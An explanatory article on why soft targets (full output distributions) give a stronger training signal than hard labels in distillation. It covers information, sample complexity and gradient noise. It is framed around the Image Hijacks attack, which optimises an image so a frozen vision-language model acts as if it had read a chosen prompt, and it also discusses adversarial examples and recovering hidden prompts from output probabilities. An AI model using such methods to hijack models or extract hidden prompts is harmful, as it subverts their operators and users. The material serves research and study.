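# Soft and Hard Targets: Why Matching a Model's Full Output Distribution Gives a Stronger Training Signal

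## Background: targets, losses and optimised inputs

A neural network learns by comparing its output with a target and adjusting its weights to bring the two closer. In classification and language modelling, the output is a probability for each possible answer, and the target can be hard or soft. A hard target assigns probability 1 to a single answer and 0 to all the others. A soft target is a full probability distribution over the answers, usually produced by another network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that soft targets with high entropy (a measure of spread, defined below) provide "much more information per training case" than hard ones. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, relied on that argument when they adjusted an image, rather than the model's weights, to make the model behave as if it had read a particular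 text prompt.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers, and they don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, qᵢ is its probability, and the sum is over all classes. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

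Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) gives the example of a network that produces the logits 10, 20 and 30 for one input and −10, 0 and 10 for another. The softmax removes the overall level of the logits, so both inputs get the same probabilities, roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.9999. Ba and Caruana consider that level worth teaching to a second network, whereas Hinton and colleagues subtract it out in their analysis of high temperatures.

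A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability .44, "the" with .33, "your" with .15 and "that" with .08. A real model would also spread a little probability over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of fifty tokens comes from fifty distributions, each conditional on all the text before it.

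Raising the temperature flattens a distribution without changing the ranking of its outcomes. At T = 2 the four probabilities above become about .35, .30, .20 and .15.

### Sampled and top-choice hard targets

Suppose this model is a teacher that provides targets for a student. The soft target for this position is the list of four probabilities. A hard target is a single token from the list, and there are two common ways to pick it. A sampled hard target is drawn at random according to these probabilities, so it is "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33% of the time, and so on. A top-choice hard target is always the most probable token, here "all".

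The difference appears with repetition. A hundred random draws from the teacher's distribution will contain "all" about 44 times and "the" about 33 times, so a student that sees enough draws can work out the distribution. Ordinary training text works similarly, with human writers in place of the teacher. According to the lecture slides *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024), a model learns the distribution if it sees enough cases where the same preceding tokens are followed by different next tokens. Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so in practice the student has to combine what it learns from similar contexts.

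Every top-choice target for the same context is "all", so collecting more of them doesn't reveal the .33 probability of "the".

An argument for soft targets can therefore hold against one kind of hard target but not the other, and papers do not always specify which kind they mean. When Bailey and colleagues describe the hard-target version of their method, they turn the teacher's logits into text with "some decoding function", which could produce either kind.

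### Cross-entropy, entropy and KL divergence

A loss is a single number that measures how badly the output misses the target. Write p for the target distribution and q for the student's. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

With a hard target on class k, every term but one vanishes and the loss is simply −log qₖ. A student that gives "all" a probability of .44 has a loss of 1.18 bits against the hard target "all". (Bits go with logarithms to base 2. Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which only rescales the numbers.)

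The entropy of a distribution is its cross-entropy with itself:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero for a hard target and largest for an even split, which gives 2 bits over four tokens. The distribution over "all", "the", "your" and "that" has an entropy of about 1.75 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far q is from p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log (pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

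The second equality holds because log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = log pᵢ − log qᵢ. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It isn't symmetric, so swapping teacher and student gives a different loss.

The term H(p) does not depend on q, so cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant when the teacher is fixed. They therefore have the same gradient and are minimised by the same student. A student that gives each of the four tokens .25 has a cross-entropy with the teacher of 2 bits and a KL divergence of 0.25 bits. For a student that matches the teacher exactly, the figures are 1.75 and 0. The difference is 1.75 bits in both cases, which is the entropy of the target. This is why a cross-entropy loss on soft targets normally levels off above zero even when the match is perfect. If the teacher changes during training, H(p) changes too, and the two losses no longer differ by a constant.

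The two kinds of hard target train the student towards different distributions. A sampled target is token k with probability pₖ, and its loss is then −log qₖ, so the expected loss is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, the same as the soft-target loss. With top-choice targets, a student that matches the teacher perfectly still has a loss of 1.18 bits. It can reach the minimum of zero only by becoming certain of "all", which moves it away from the teacher's distribution.

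### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually its soft targets. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published an early version, "model compression", in 2006. They passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their predictions, and trained one small network on the resulting scores. Ba and Caruana later reported that these small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate. In 2014, they used the same idea to test whether deep networks need their depth. They trained shallow networks to match the logits of deep ones by minimising the squared difference, and found that this worked better than minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student.

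Hinton and colleagues credited Caruana's group, added the temperature and named the method "distillation". The teacher and student both run at the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. At very high temperatures this amounts to matching logits, provided that each set of logits has a mean of zero, so the method of Caruana's group is a special case. When the correct labels are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss on these hard targets, and they generally got the best results when it had a considerably lower weight than the soft-target loss.

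### Training an input while the weights stay frozen

All of these students are networks, and training adjusts their weights by gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would change as each weight changes, and then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Nothing in the calculus requires the adjustable numbers to be weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, can equally well return the gradient with respect to the input. The weights can then stay frozen while the pixels of an image move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both uses into one expression:

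min over θ of the average of ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

A defender picks the weights θ to make the loss L small, while an attacker picks a small change δ to the input x to make the same loss large. This attacker needs white-box access, meaning the ability to read the weights and compute gradients through them.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the resulting inputs the name "adversarial examples". They started from an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for a small change r that minimised

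c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with every pixel kept in its legal range. The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the network towards the chosen label. Against AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, they took pictures that the network had recognised correctly and got it to label them all "ostrich", with changes that a person would hardly notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such small changes are enough. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With n input numbers and weights of average size m, moving every input number by ε in the direction that increases the output raises it by εmn. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the increase in output grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has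 150,528 input numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them.

The search might still get stuck, because the loss of a deep network is a rugged function of its input. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They used classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result is only weak evidence that an attacker's search would work on large models that write text.

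Gradient descent works well on images because it can change pixel values slightly, whereas it has no direct way to move from one text token to a slightly different one. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so they give an attacker a continuous input to optimise.

An attacker who only wants a mistake can increase the loss on the correct label, but one who wants to control the output has to choose a target. This choice is easy for a classifier. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), a study of a defence for image classifiers, uses the usual loss, which is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a hard target on the class that the attacker wants. An attacker may want more from a model that writes text, such as a particular sentence or a whole way of answering questions.

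### Perturbation budgets

Attackers often need the altered image to pass for an ordinary one, so researchers set a budget for the change. The most common budget limits the largest change to any single colour value. These values run from 0 to 255 in standard images, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and usually nearly all of them do. According to Bailey and colleagues, RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, applies this budget to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A much smaller change can fool an undefended network. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by using a change the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

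The usual way to stay within a budget is projected gradient descent. After each step, the software moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

### Scoring a whole reply

A target for a language model normally covers many tokens, and each of the model's predictions depends on the tokens before it. Early in training the student's own first token is likely to be wrong, and the predictions that follow it would then be continuations of the wrong text. Teacher forcing avoids this. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, describe the procedure for transformers, the networks behind current language models: at every position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself, and the loss depends on the probability that it gives to the correct next one. For a target reply y₁, y₂, … yₙ the total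 is

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | input, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The "teacher" in teacher forcing is the supplied text, not the teacher in distillation. Besides keeping the student on the supplied text, teacher forcing lets a transformer score every position in one pass. It also avoids sampling tokens, a random step that gradients can't pass through. In real use, however, the model has to continue from its own tokens, so a low loss under teacher forcing doesn't guarantee a good reply.

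With soft targets, the cross-entropy with the teacher's whole distribution replaces −log q(yₜ) at each position. The earlier tokens still have to come from a specific text, which Bailey and colleagues get by decoding the teacher's logits. A soft target for a reply is thus a series of next-token distributions, each conditioned on the earlier tokens of that text. A distribution over all possible replies would be too large to compute, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a billion replies of two tokens.

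Someone training an input against a frozen model can use either a single token or the teacher's full distribution as the target at each position, while keeping the contexts, forced text and pixel budget the same. Which target provides more training signal per example, and why?

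## How much a soft target says that a hard target does not

Hinton and colleagues said that soft targets with high entropy carry more information than hard targets and give gradients that vary less from case to case. The claim about information would be false without the high-entropy condition, because a teacher that gives one answer a probability of 1 produces a soft target identical to the hard one.

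### Two handwritten 2s

The best-known example in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a good classifier labels correctly almost every time, with very high confidence. One image of a 2 may get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. The hard target is "2" for both images, but the soft targets show that the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. Over thousands of images, such ratios show which digits resemble each other. The entropy of these soft targets is close to zero, so the example seems at first to break the paper's condition that informative soft targets have high entropy.

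Hinton and colleagues considered the ratios valuable but pointed out that they have very little influence on the ordinary loss. Suppose a student mixes up the two images and swaps the figures. The KL divergence from teacher to student is then

(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹) × log₂(1000) ≈ 0.00001 bits

When the teacher is practically certain of the correct digit, a student that gives it a probability of 0.9999 has a loss about fourteen times as large. Gradient descent will therefore do little to reduce the smaller loss.

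Raising the temperature to T = 5 gives the first image probabilities of about .927 for 2, .058 for 3 and .015 for 7, counting only these three digits. The same swap now increases the loss by 0.087 bits, almost nine thousand times as much as before. The experimenter can therefore partly create the high entropy that the claim requires by raising the temperature.

It is less clear whether the small ratios should get the extra weight. The teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so the difference between probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ may be noise. Hinton and colleagues treated this as an empirical question. High entropy alone doesn't make a soft target informative. At an extremely high temperature, every soft target approaches the same even split, which has the largest possible entropy but no longer distinguishes one image of a 2 from another.

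### Counting bits

A sampled hard target specifies one of K outputs, which takes at most log₂ K bits. That is about 3.3 bits for ten digits and 15 bits for 32,000 tokens.

Some of those bits are only chance. Let P be the teacher's distribution for an example, which the student doesn't know yet, and Y the label drawn from it. The amount that Y reveals about P is their mutual information:

I(Y; P) = H(average of P) − average of H(P)

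The first term is the student's uncertainty about the label before seeing it. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the student already knew P. With ten equally common digits, the first term is 3.3 bits. If the teacher is always certain, the second term is zero, so the label provides all 3.3 bits and fully determines P. If the teacher's distributions have an average entropy of 2 bits, the label provides only 1.3 bits about them. The higher the teacher's entropy, the less a single label reveals about the distribution it was drawn from, which is one way to make Hinton and colleagues' condition exact.

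A top-choice hard target has no such randomness, but it too is limited to log₂ K bits.

The soft target is P itself, and its size in bits depends on how precisely one writes down the probabilities. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing every probability that Llama 3, a family of open language models, assigns over a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes. That is about 128,000 bytes per position, whereas a hard target, the index of a single token, fits into 17 bits. Storage size is only an upper bound on the information in the soft target, because many of the probabilities are tiny and they are far from independent.

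A more informative measure is the number of labels the teacher would have to draw from its distribution to convey the same information. Suppose a token's probability is either 0.001 or 0.003. In a thousand draws it should appear about once or about three times, and counts that small vary too much to tell the two probabilities apart. In five thousand draws it should appear about 5 or about 15 times. A student that chooses 0.003 whenever the count reaches ten will be wrong about 3% of the time if the true probability is 0.001, and about 7% of the time if it is 0.003. So a fairly reliable answer takes a few thousand draws, while a soft target gives the probability in one example. For the first handwritten 2, the teacher would have to draw about three million labels before the student had a 95% chance of seeing at least one "3".

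A student rarely needs every probability for every example, though, so the count matters less in practice. Anshumann and colleagues trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using a teacher ten times its size. At each position they drew tokens from the teacher repeatedly and used their frequencies as the target. With an average of 12 distinct tokens per position, the student reached a loss of 2.75, the same as with the teacher's full distribution, compared with 2.81 without a teacher. Twelve tokens approximate any one distribution only roughly, but the errors are unbiased and largely cancel over billions of positions.

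Keeping only the teacher's 12 most probable tokens gave a loss of 2.87, worse than training without a teacher. Dropping the rest pushes their probabilities towards zero and inflates those of the 12 that remain, and this bias does not average out over more text. Random sampling error shrinks as the amount of text grows, so the complete distribution's advantage over a modest sample is likely to be largest when examples are few.

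### How many examples a student needs

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how many examples a student needs in a deliberately simple setting. There are S possible inputs and A possible labels, and the teacher has a fixed distribution over the labels for each input. The student gets n examples, each a random input and a label drawn from the teacher's distribution for that input. The error is the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's distributions, averaged over the inputs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

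Zhao and Zhu compared three levels of access, using OpenAI's models as examples. The interface for GPT-4 returned only text, an early interface for GPT-3 also returned the log-probability of each token it produced, and anyone can download GPT-2 and read all its logits. For each level, they proved how fast the error falls in the worst case and that no student can do better. The last column below omits constants and logarithms.

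| What comes with each input | Error after n examples | Examples needed for S = 100, A = 1,000 and an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled label | √(SA/n) | 10,000,000 |
| A sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 1,000,000 |
| The full soft target | S/n | 1,000 |

With labels alone, the student can do no better than estimate probabilities by counting how often each label appears with each input. If n examples are spread evenly over S inputs, each input appears about n/S times, and the estimated frequencies over A labels are off by about √(SA/n). Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

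When each label comes with its probability, the student learns that probability exactly from one example. The remaining error comes from labels that haven't appeared yet, and halving it takes twice as many examples. With soft targets, one example gives the probabilities of all the labels for its input. The error then comes only from inputs that haven't appeared in training, so it doesn't depend on the number of labels.

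Dividing the first requirement by the last shows that a student with hard labels needs about A/ε times as many examples as a student with soft ones to reach an error ε. The factor is 10,000 in the table, and it would be 100,000 for an error of 0.01. Soft targets therefore have a larger advantage when there are many possible outputs, as in a language model's vocabulary, and when the match must be close.

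These are worst cases, and easier cases need far fewer examples. If the 100 inputs are equally common, 230 soft targets leave about a tenth of them unseen, and the expected error shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

#### A loss that learns the wrong distribution

A student at the middle level receives the probability p of each sampled label. If it is trained to minimise −p log q, where q is its own probability for that label, it learns the wrong distribution. This loss is the label's term in the soft-target cross-entropy, but the label is also sampled with frequency p, so p is counted twice. Zhao and Zhu proved that the student then converges to a distribution proportional to p². In the earlier example from Jurafsky and Martin, the probabilities of "all", "the", "your" and "that" would change from .44, .33, .15 and .08 to about .58, .33, .07 and .02.

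More data only brings the student closer to these wrong values. The distortion disappears when the teacher is certain or splits its probability evenly, but generally not in other cases. Zhao and Zhu correct it by minimising (log q − log p)² for each sampled label. This loss is zero exactly when q equals p, however often the label appears. It is a variant of the squared loss on logits that Ba and Caruana used.

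#### When the teacher is nearly certain

Hard labels do much better when the teacher has little doubt. For this case Zhao and Zhu derived an upper bound on the expected error, again up to constants:

√(ξSA/n) + S/n

Here ξ is twice the largest total probability that the teacher assigns, on any input, to labels other than its top one. If the top label always gets at least 99.9%, ξ is at most 0.002, and the student in the table needs a little over 20,000 hard labels instead of ten million. It still needs only about 1,000 soft targets, so the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 20. The theorem therefore agrees with Hinton and colleagues' condition.

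Total variation doesn't show a benefit from soft targets for the two 2s, however, because it gives rare labels almost no weight. A student that answered "2" with complete certainty for both images would have an error of one in a million. Any value in the ratios between the rare labels' probabilities has to come from helping the student generalise to images it hasn't seen.

The theorem also leaves out generalisation, because its student treats every input as unrelated to the others. Real networks apply what they learn from one input to others, so the numbers in the table don't predict their results. The ranking of soft targets above hard ones is more likely to hold. Anyone who has a soft target can draw as many hard labels from it as they like, so a soft target is at least as useful as a hard one to a student that makes the best use of its data.

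### Resemblances between classes

*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) counts the kind of information that the handwritten 2s illustrate. It breaks labels into comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z", each worth at most one bit, where x, y and z can be examples or class centres. The hard label "dog" implies that a picture is closer to the centre of the dog class than to any other centre. A soft label ranks all the centres by closeness, so it also shows whether the picture is closer to the wolf class or the cat class.

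For n examples and k classes, the number of comparisons is

hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

With ten examples and ten classes, hard labels give 180 comparisons and soft labels give 900. With ten examples and a thousand classes, hard labels give about 10,000 and soft labels about 5 million. For k classes, these formulas give roughly k/2 times as many comparisons with soft labels as with hard ones, whatever the number of examples.

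The number of examples also affects how much of the whole structure the labels determine. With one example per class, soft labels supply about a quarter of all possible comparisons, and this share holds steady as the number of classes grows, while the share from hard labels shrinks towards zero. With far more examples than classes, both shares fall at the same rate, and the two kinds of label end up comparable if there are few classes. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggested that this is why training on very large datasets with hard labels works as well as it does.

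The count makes the strong assumption that the probabilities in a soft label reflect distances to the class centres. It also ignores that some comparisons follow from others. Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore checked it against people's judgements of how similar pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs are. Labels with more entropy generally recovered these judgements better, up to a point beyond which they did worse. Mixing a uniform distribution into hard labels brought no improvement, because the entropy has to come from something in the example and this method adds it without reference to the picture.

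*Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2019) gives a more extreme demonstration, compressing MNIST into a handful of synthetic images by adjusting the pixels and the soft labels together. A small network trained on only five of these images classified the ten digits with almost 92% accuracy. With hard labels, five images could represent at most five digits, and the network would have no examples of the rest. The result shows how much information a soft label can carry, but an ordinary teacher's labels may carry less. These labels were optimized rather than taken from a teacher's predictions, and the basic method tunes the images to a network whose starting weights are known.

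The best teacher seems to depend on the number of examples. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) compares two sources of soft labels for synthetic photographs of dog breeds. The higher-entropy labels from a teacher stopped early in training produced a better student when there was one image per breed, but the sharper labels from a fully trained teacher were better with ten or fifty.

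### The limit set by the hidden vector

A soft target over 100,000 tokens does not contain 100,000 separate facts. A language model computes all of its logits from one list of numbers, the final hidden vector h. Each token v has its own fixed vector wᵥ, and its logit is the product

zᵥ = wᵥ · h

The length of h, written D, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. Suppose D is 2 and the vectors for "all", "the" and "your" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logit for "your" is then always the sum of the other two, so it adds no information for anyone who knows the three vectors. In a real model the dependencies are less obvious, but D numbers still determine every logit. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that it also prevents the model from representing every possible distribution over its vocabulary.

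Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the bottleneck to compress soft targets without loss. They take the logarithms of D + 1 probabilities and subtract one of them from the rest, which leaves D numbers. For a suitable choice of tokens, these determine the hidden vector up to a fixed linear transformation. By an outside estimate of D for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, about 4,600 of its 100,277 log-probabilities are enough to calculate the rest.

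The bottleneck limits a soft target to 4,600 real numbers, but that is still far more information than the 17 bits of a token's index. For Bailey and colleagues, teacher and student are the same frozen model with different inputs, so they share the vectors wᵥ. If different hidden vectors always produce different distributions, the student can match the teacher's distribution at a position only by reproducing the teacher's final hidden vector there. Matching a hard target requires much less, since a huge range of hidden vectors makes the same token the most probable one.

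Nazir and colleagues also trained a second network on two million instructions to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a language model's output probabilities. Given only the distribution over the reply's first token, it recovered 24% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word. A network that saw only which token came first could give at most 32,000 different answers, one for each token in the vocabulary. If it had to pick among two million equally likely prompts, it would be right at most 1.6% of the time.

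The 24% recovery rate applies to prompts similar to the training data. On two collections that differed from that data, recovery from a single distribution fell to 3.2% and 1.5%. Later positions add information that the first lacks, and using distributions from up to 64 positions raised recovery on the similar prompts to 51%.

### The teacher's memories and mistakes

All the information in a soft target describes the teacher's probabilities, whether they are right or wrong. A student that matches them closely therefore copies the teacher's errors along with its accurate probabilities.

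In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) used random labels so that a student could learn them only from its teacher, not from general knowledge of the world. They generated 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, assigned each sequence one of a thousand classes at random, and trained GPT-2 until it had memorised them. They then trained a second GPT-2 on the teacher's soft targets for 80% of the sequences. On the unseen 20%, this student picked the teacher's class 65% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When the student had soft targets for only 20% of the sequences, it got 21% of the others right.

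No pattern connects the sequences with their classes, so correct hard labels for some sequences don't help predict the labels for the rest. The soft targets must have contained information about the teacher's weights.

Behrens and Zdeborová used a linear model with two classes to show how a student can learn answers its teacher memorised without being shown them. The teacher's logit is a weighted sum of d input numbers, so each logit gives the student one equation for the d unknown weights. With d independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce every answer the teacher would give. A hard label gives only the sign of the sum. In their experiment d was 1,600, and the student answered almost all the unseen examples correctly once it had about 1,600 logits.

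In networks with one hidden layer, setting the smallest probabilities in each soft target to zero made the student worse on the unseen examples. This supports Hinton and colleagues' view that these probabilities hold real information, although here the information was about arbitrary labels.

Copying the teacher closely is a drawback when the teacher hasn't learned the general rule. Behrens and Zdeborová also trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112. They stopped training some teachers after these had memorised their training examples but before they had learned the rule. Students trained on these teachers' outputs at a temperature of 10 failed on new sums just as their teachers did, even after five times as much training. At a temperature of 0.1, where the soft targets are almost hard, the students' results no longer depended on the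 teacher, and with enough examples they learned the rule.

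## What each kind of target does to the gradient

The student learns from a target only through the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the student's distribution minus the target, so we can compare soft and hard targets by subtracting each from the student's distribution.

### Deriving q − p

At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of a softmax probability is

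log qᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Substituting this into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the target probabilities add up to 1, gives

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is −pᵢ. The derivative of the second is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qᵢ. Therefore

∂H/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

*Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2021) derives the same result in more steps, using the derivative of each probability. The KL divergence has the same gradient.

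Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the logit of any class the student gives too little probability and lowers the others. Backpropagation multiplies q − p by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights (or the pixels, when training an image), and these derivatives don't depend on the target.

### One student, three kinds of target

Suppose a teacher gives classes A, B and C the probabilities p = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). If the student already matches them exactly, then training should not change the student.

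| Target | How often it occurs | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Soft target | Always | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sampled label A | 70% | (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) |
| Sampled label B | 25% | (0.70, −0.75, 0.05) |
| Sampled label C | 5% | (0.70, 0.25, −0.95) |
| Top-choice label A | Always | (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) |

Every sampled label pushes the student away from the correct distribution, but the pushes cancel on average. For class A the average is 0.70 × (−0.30) + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0, and the same holds for B and C. What remains is noise. Its total variance is the average squared length of the three gradients:

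0.70 × 0.155 + 0.25 × 1.055 + 0.05 × 1.455 = 0.445

A shorter calculation gives the same number. The target for class i is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Summing these variances over all classes gives 1 − Σpᵢ² = 1 − 0.555 = 0.445.

That formula doesn't depend on the student's distribution, so the noise stays the same throughout training while the average gradient, which is the useful part, shrinks. For a student that starts from an even split, the average gradient is (−0.37, 0.08, 0.28), with a squared length of 0.22. The noise from a single label is already twice as large. Once the student matches the teacher, the average gradient is zero and only the noise remains.

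The top-choice target has no noise, but it trains the student toward the wrong distribution. Its gradient is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) every time, so the logit for A keeps rising relative to the others, and the gradient fades only as A's probability approaches 1. More examples or a smaller learning rate won't change this endpoint. The gradient's direction is also wrong from the start. For the student with an even split, it is (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which pushes B and C down equally although the teacher assigns B five times the probability of C.

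### Where the noise matters

The quantity 1 − Σpᵢ² makes Hinton and colleagues' claim about gradients easy to check. It is about 0.67 for the teacher that chose between "all", "the", "your" and "that". For a handwritten 2 with a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3, it is about 0.000002, so there is practically no noise for a soft target to remove.

Averaging k labels drawn for the same input also divides the variance by k, and a soft target corresponds to averaging unlimited draws. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves the same 1/k rate for students fitted by linear regression, both for the noise in their targets and for the disagreement between students trained on separate sets of teacher responses.

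Hinton and colleagues, however, meant variance "between training cases", which comes both from the random label and from different inputs calling for different corrections. Soft targets don't remove the second source unless the student can match the teacher on every input. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2015) assumed that it can in *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer*, where they argued that the gradient variance goes to zero with soft targets as the student learns, but cannot with hard targets, even after training has converged.

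In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied students that are too limited to match their teacher. They used generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with a teacher that sees every input feature and a student that sees only some of them. Training on real labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same student. Both gradients include the mismatch between student and teacher, but training on real labels is noisier because its gradient also includes the variance of the label. Accordingly, in simulations with logistic regression, soft targets had a larger advantage when the labels were more random and when the student had more of the teacher's features.

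Xie and colleagues then tested for the same pattern in language models. They used GPT-2 medium to sort web text into subsets by the entropy of its next-token predictions. On each subset, they trained the smaller GPT-2 either on the actual next tokens or on soft targets from a GPT-2 medium trained on that subset. The smaller model reached a given validation loss in fewer steps with soft targets on every subset, and the difference was largest on the highest-entropy text. The models are far from linear, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the result follows the pattern it predicts.

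Noise has a different effect when the learning rate is constant. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, give a bound on the expected squared distance between the student's weights and the best ones after t steps:

(1 − αμ)ᵗ × (squared distance at the start) + (2α/μ) × σ

Here α is the learning rate, μ describes how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and σ is the average squared gradient of individual examples at the minimum. With hard labels σ is positive, so the student keeps moving around the minimum at a distance that grows with α. If the targets are the true probabilities and the student can represent them, the gradient of every example is zero at the minimum, so σ is zero and the second term disappears.

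In a simulation by Morad and colleagues, the loss fell equally fast for all targets at a given learning rate, but with hard labels it levelled off at a higher value and fluctuated more. Xie and colleagues found faster convergence with soft targets because they used a learning rate that shrinks over time. Students trained on either kind of target then eventually reach the minimum, but those trained on soft targets get there sooner because their gradients are less noisy.

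Hinton and colleagues also said that soft targets often permit a much higher learning rate. Morad and colleagues provide some theoretical support, since they could guarantee convergence over a range of learning rates twice as wide with true probabilities as with hard labels. Xie and colleagues found that the best learning rate for distillation was also sometimes larger in practice.

### Targets that keep only the likeliest tokens

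The bias from keeping only the teacher's K most probable tokens is visible in the gradient, which Anshumann and colleagues derived. If s is the total probability of the tokens that remain, it is

s·qᵢ − pᵢ for a token on the list, and s·qᵢ for any other token

The gradient from a top-K target is zero only when the student gives each listed token probability pᵢ/s and every other token zero, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for the token and s is the sum of those probabilities over the listed tokens. When K = 1, the gradient is the top-choice gradient multiplied by the teacher's probability for that token, so a top-choice target is the extreme case of the same bias.

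Anshumann and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients that partial and complete soft targets gave their small language model on one large batch. With the top 12 tokens, the angle was 58°, and the gradient was 2.4 times as long as the one from complete targets. With the top 300, the angle was still 30°. When they instead drew tokens at random, getting 12 distinct tokens on average, the angle was only 4° and the gradient had the right length.

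Combining all the missing tokens into one "ghost" token removes part of the bias. The listed tokens then get exactly the gradient q − p. The others get a gradient proportional to the student's probabilities, which adjusts their total probability but doesn't reflect how the teacher divides it among them. With 50 tokens, the ghost token lowered the student's loss from 2.80 to 2.77, compared with 2.75 for complete soft targets.

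### Temperature and the factor T²

When both networks run at a temperature T, the chain rule adds a factor of 1/T to the gradient:

∂H/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

Here q and p are the softened distributions. Raising T also brings these two closer together, which shrinks the gradient further. Hinton and colleagues worked out the combined effect for temperatures that are high compared with the logits. Write v for the teacher's logits and N for the number of classes. For small x, exp(x) is approximately 1 + x, so

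qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

and likewise for pᵢ with v in place of z. If each set of logits has a mean of zero, the sums vanish and both denominators become N. The ones cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

∂H/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT²)

Apart from the constant 1/(NT²), this is the gradient of ½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)², the squared error between the logits. At high temperatures, distillation therefore becomes the logit matching that Caruana's group used.

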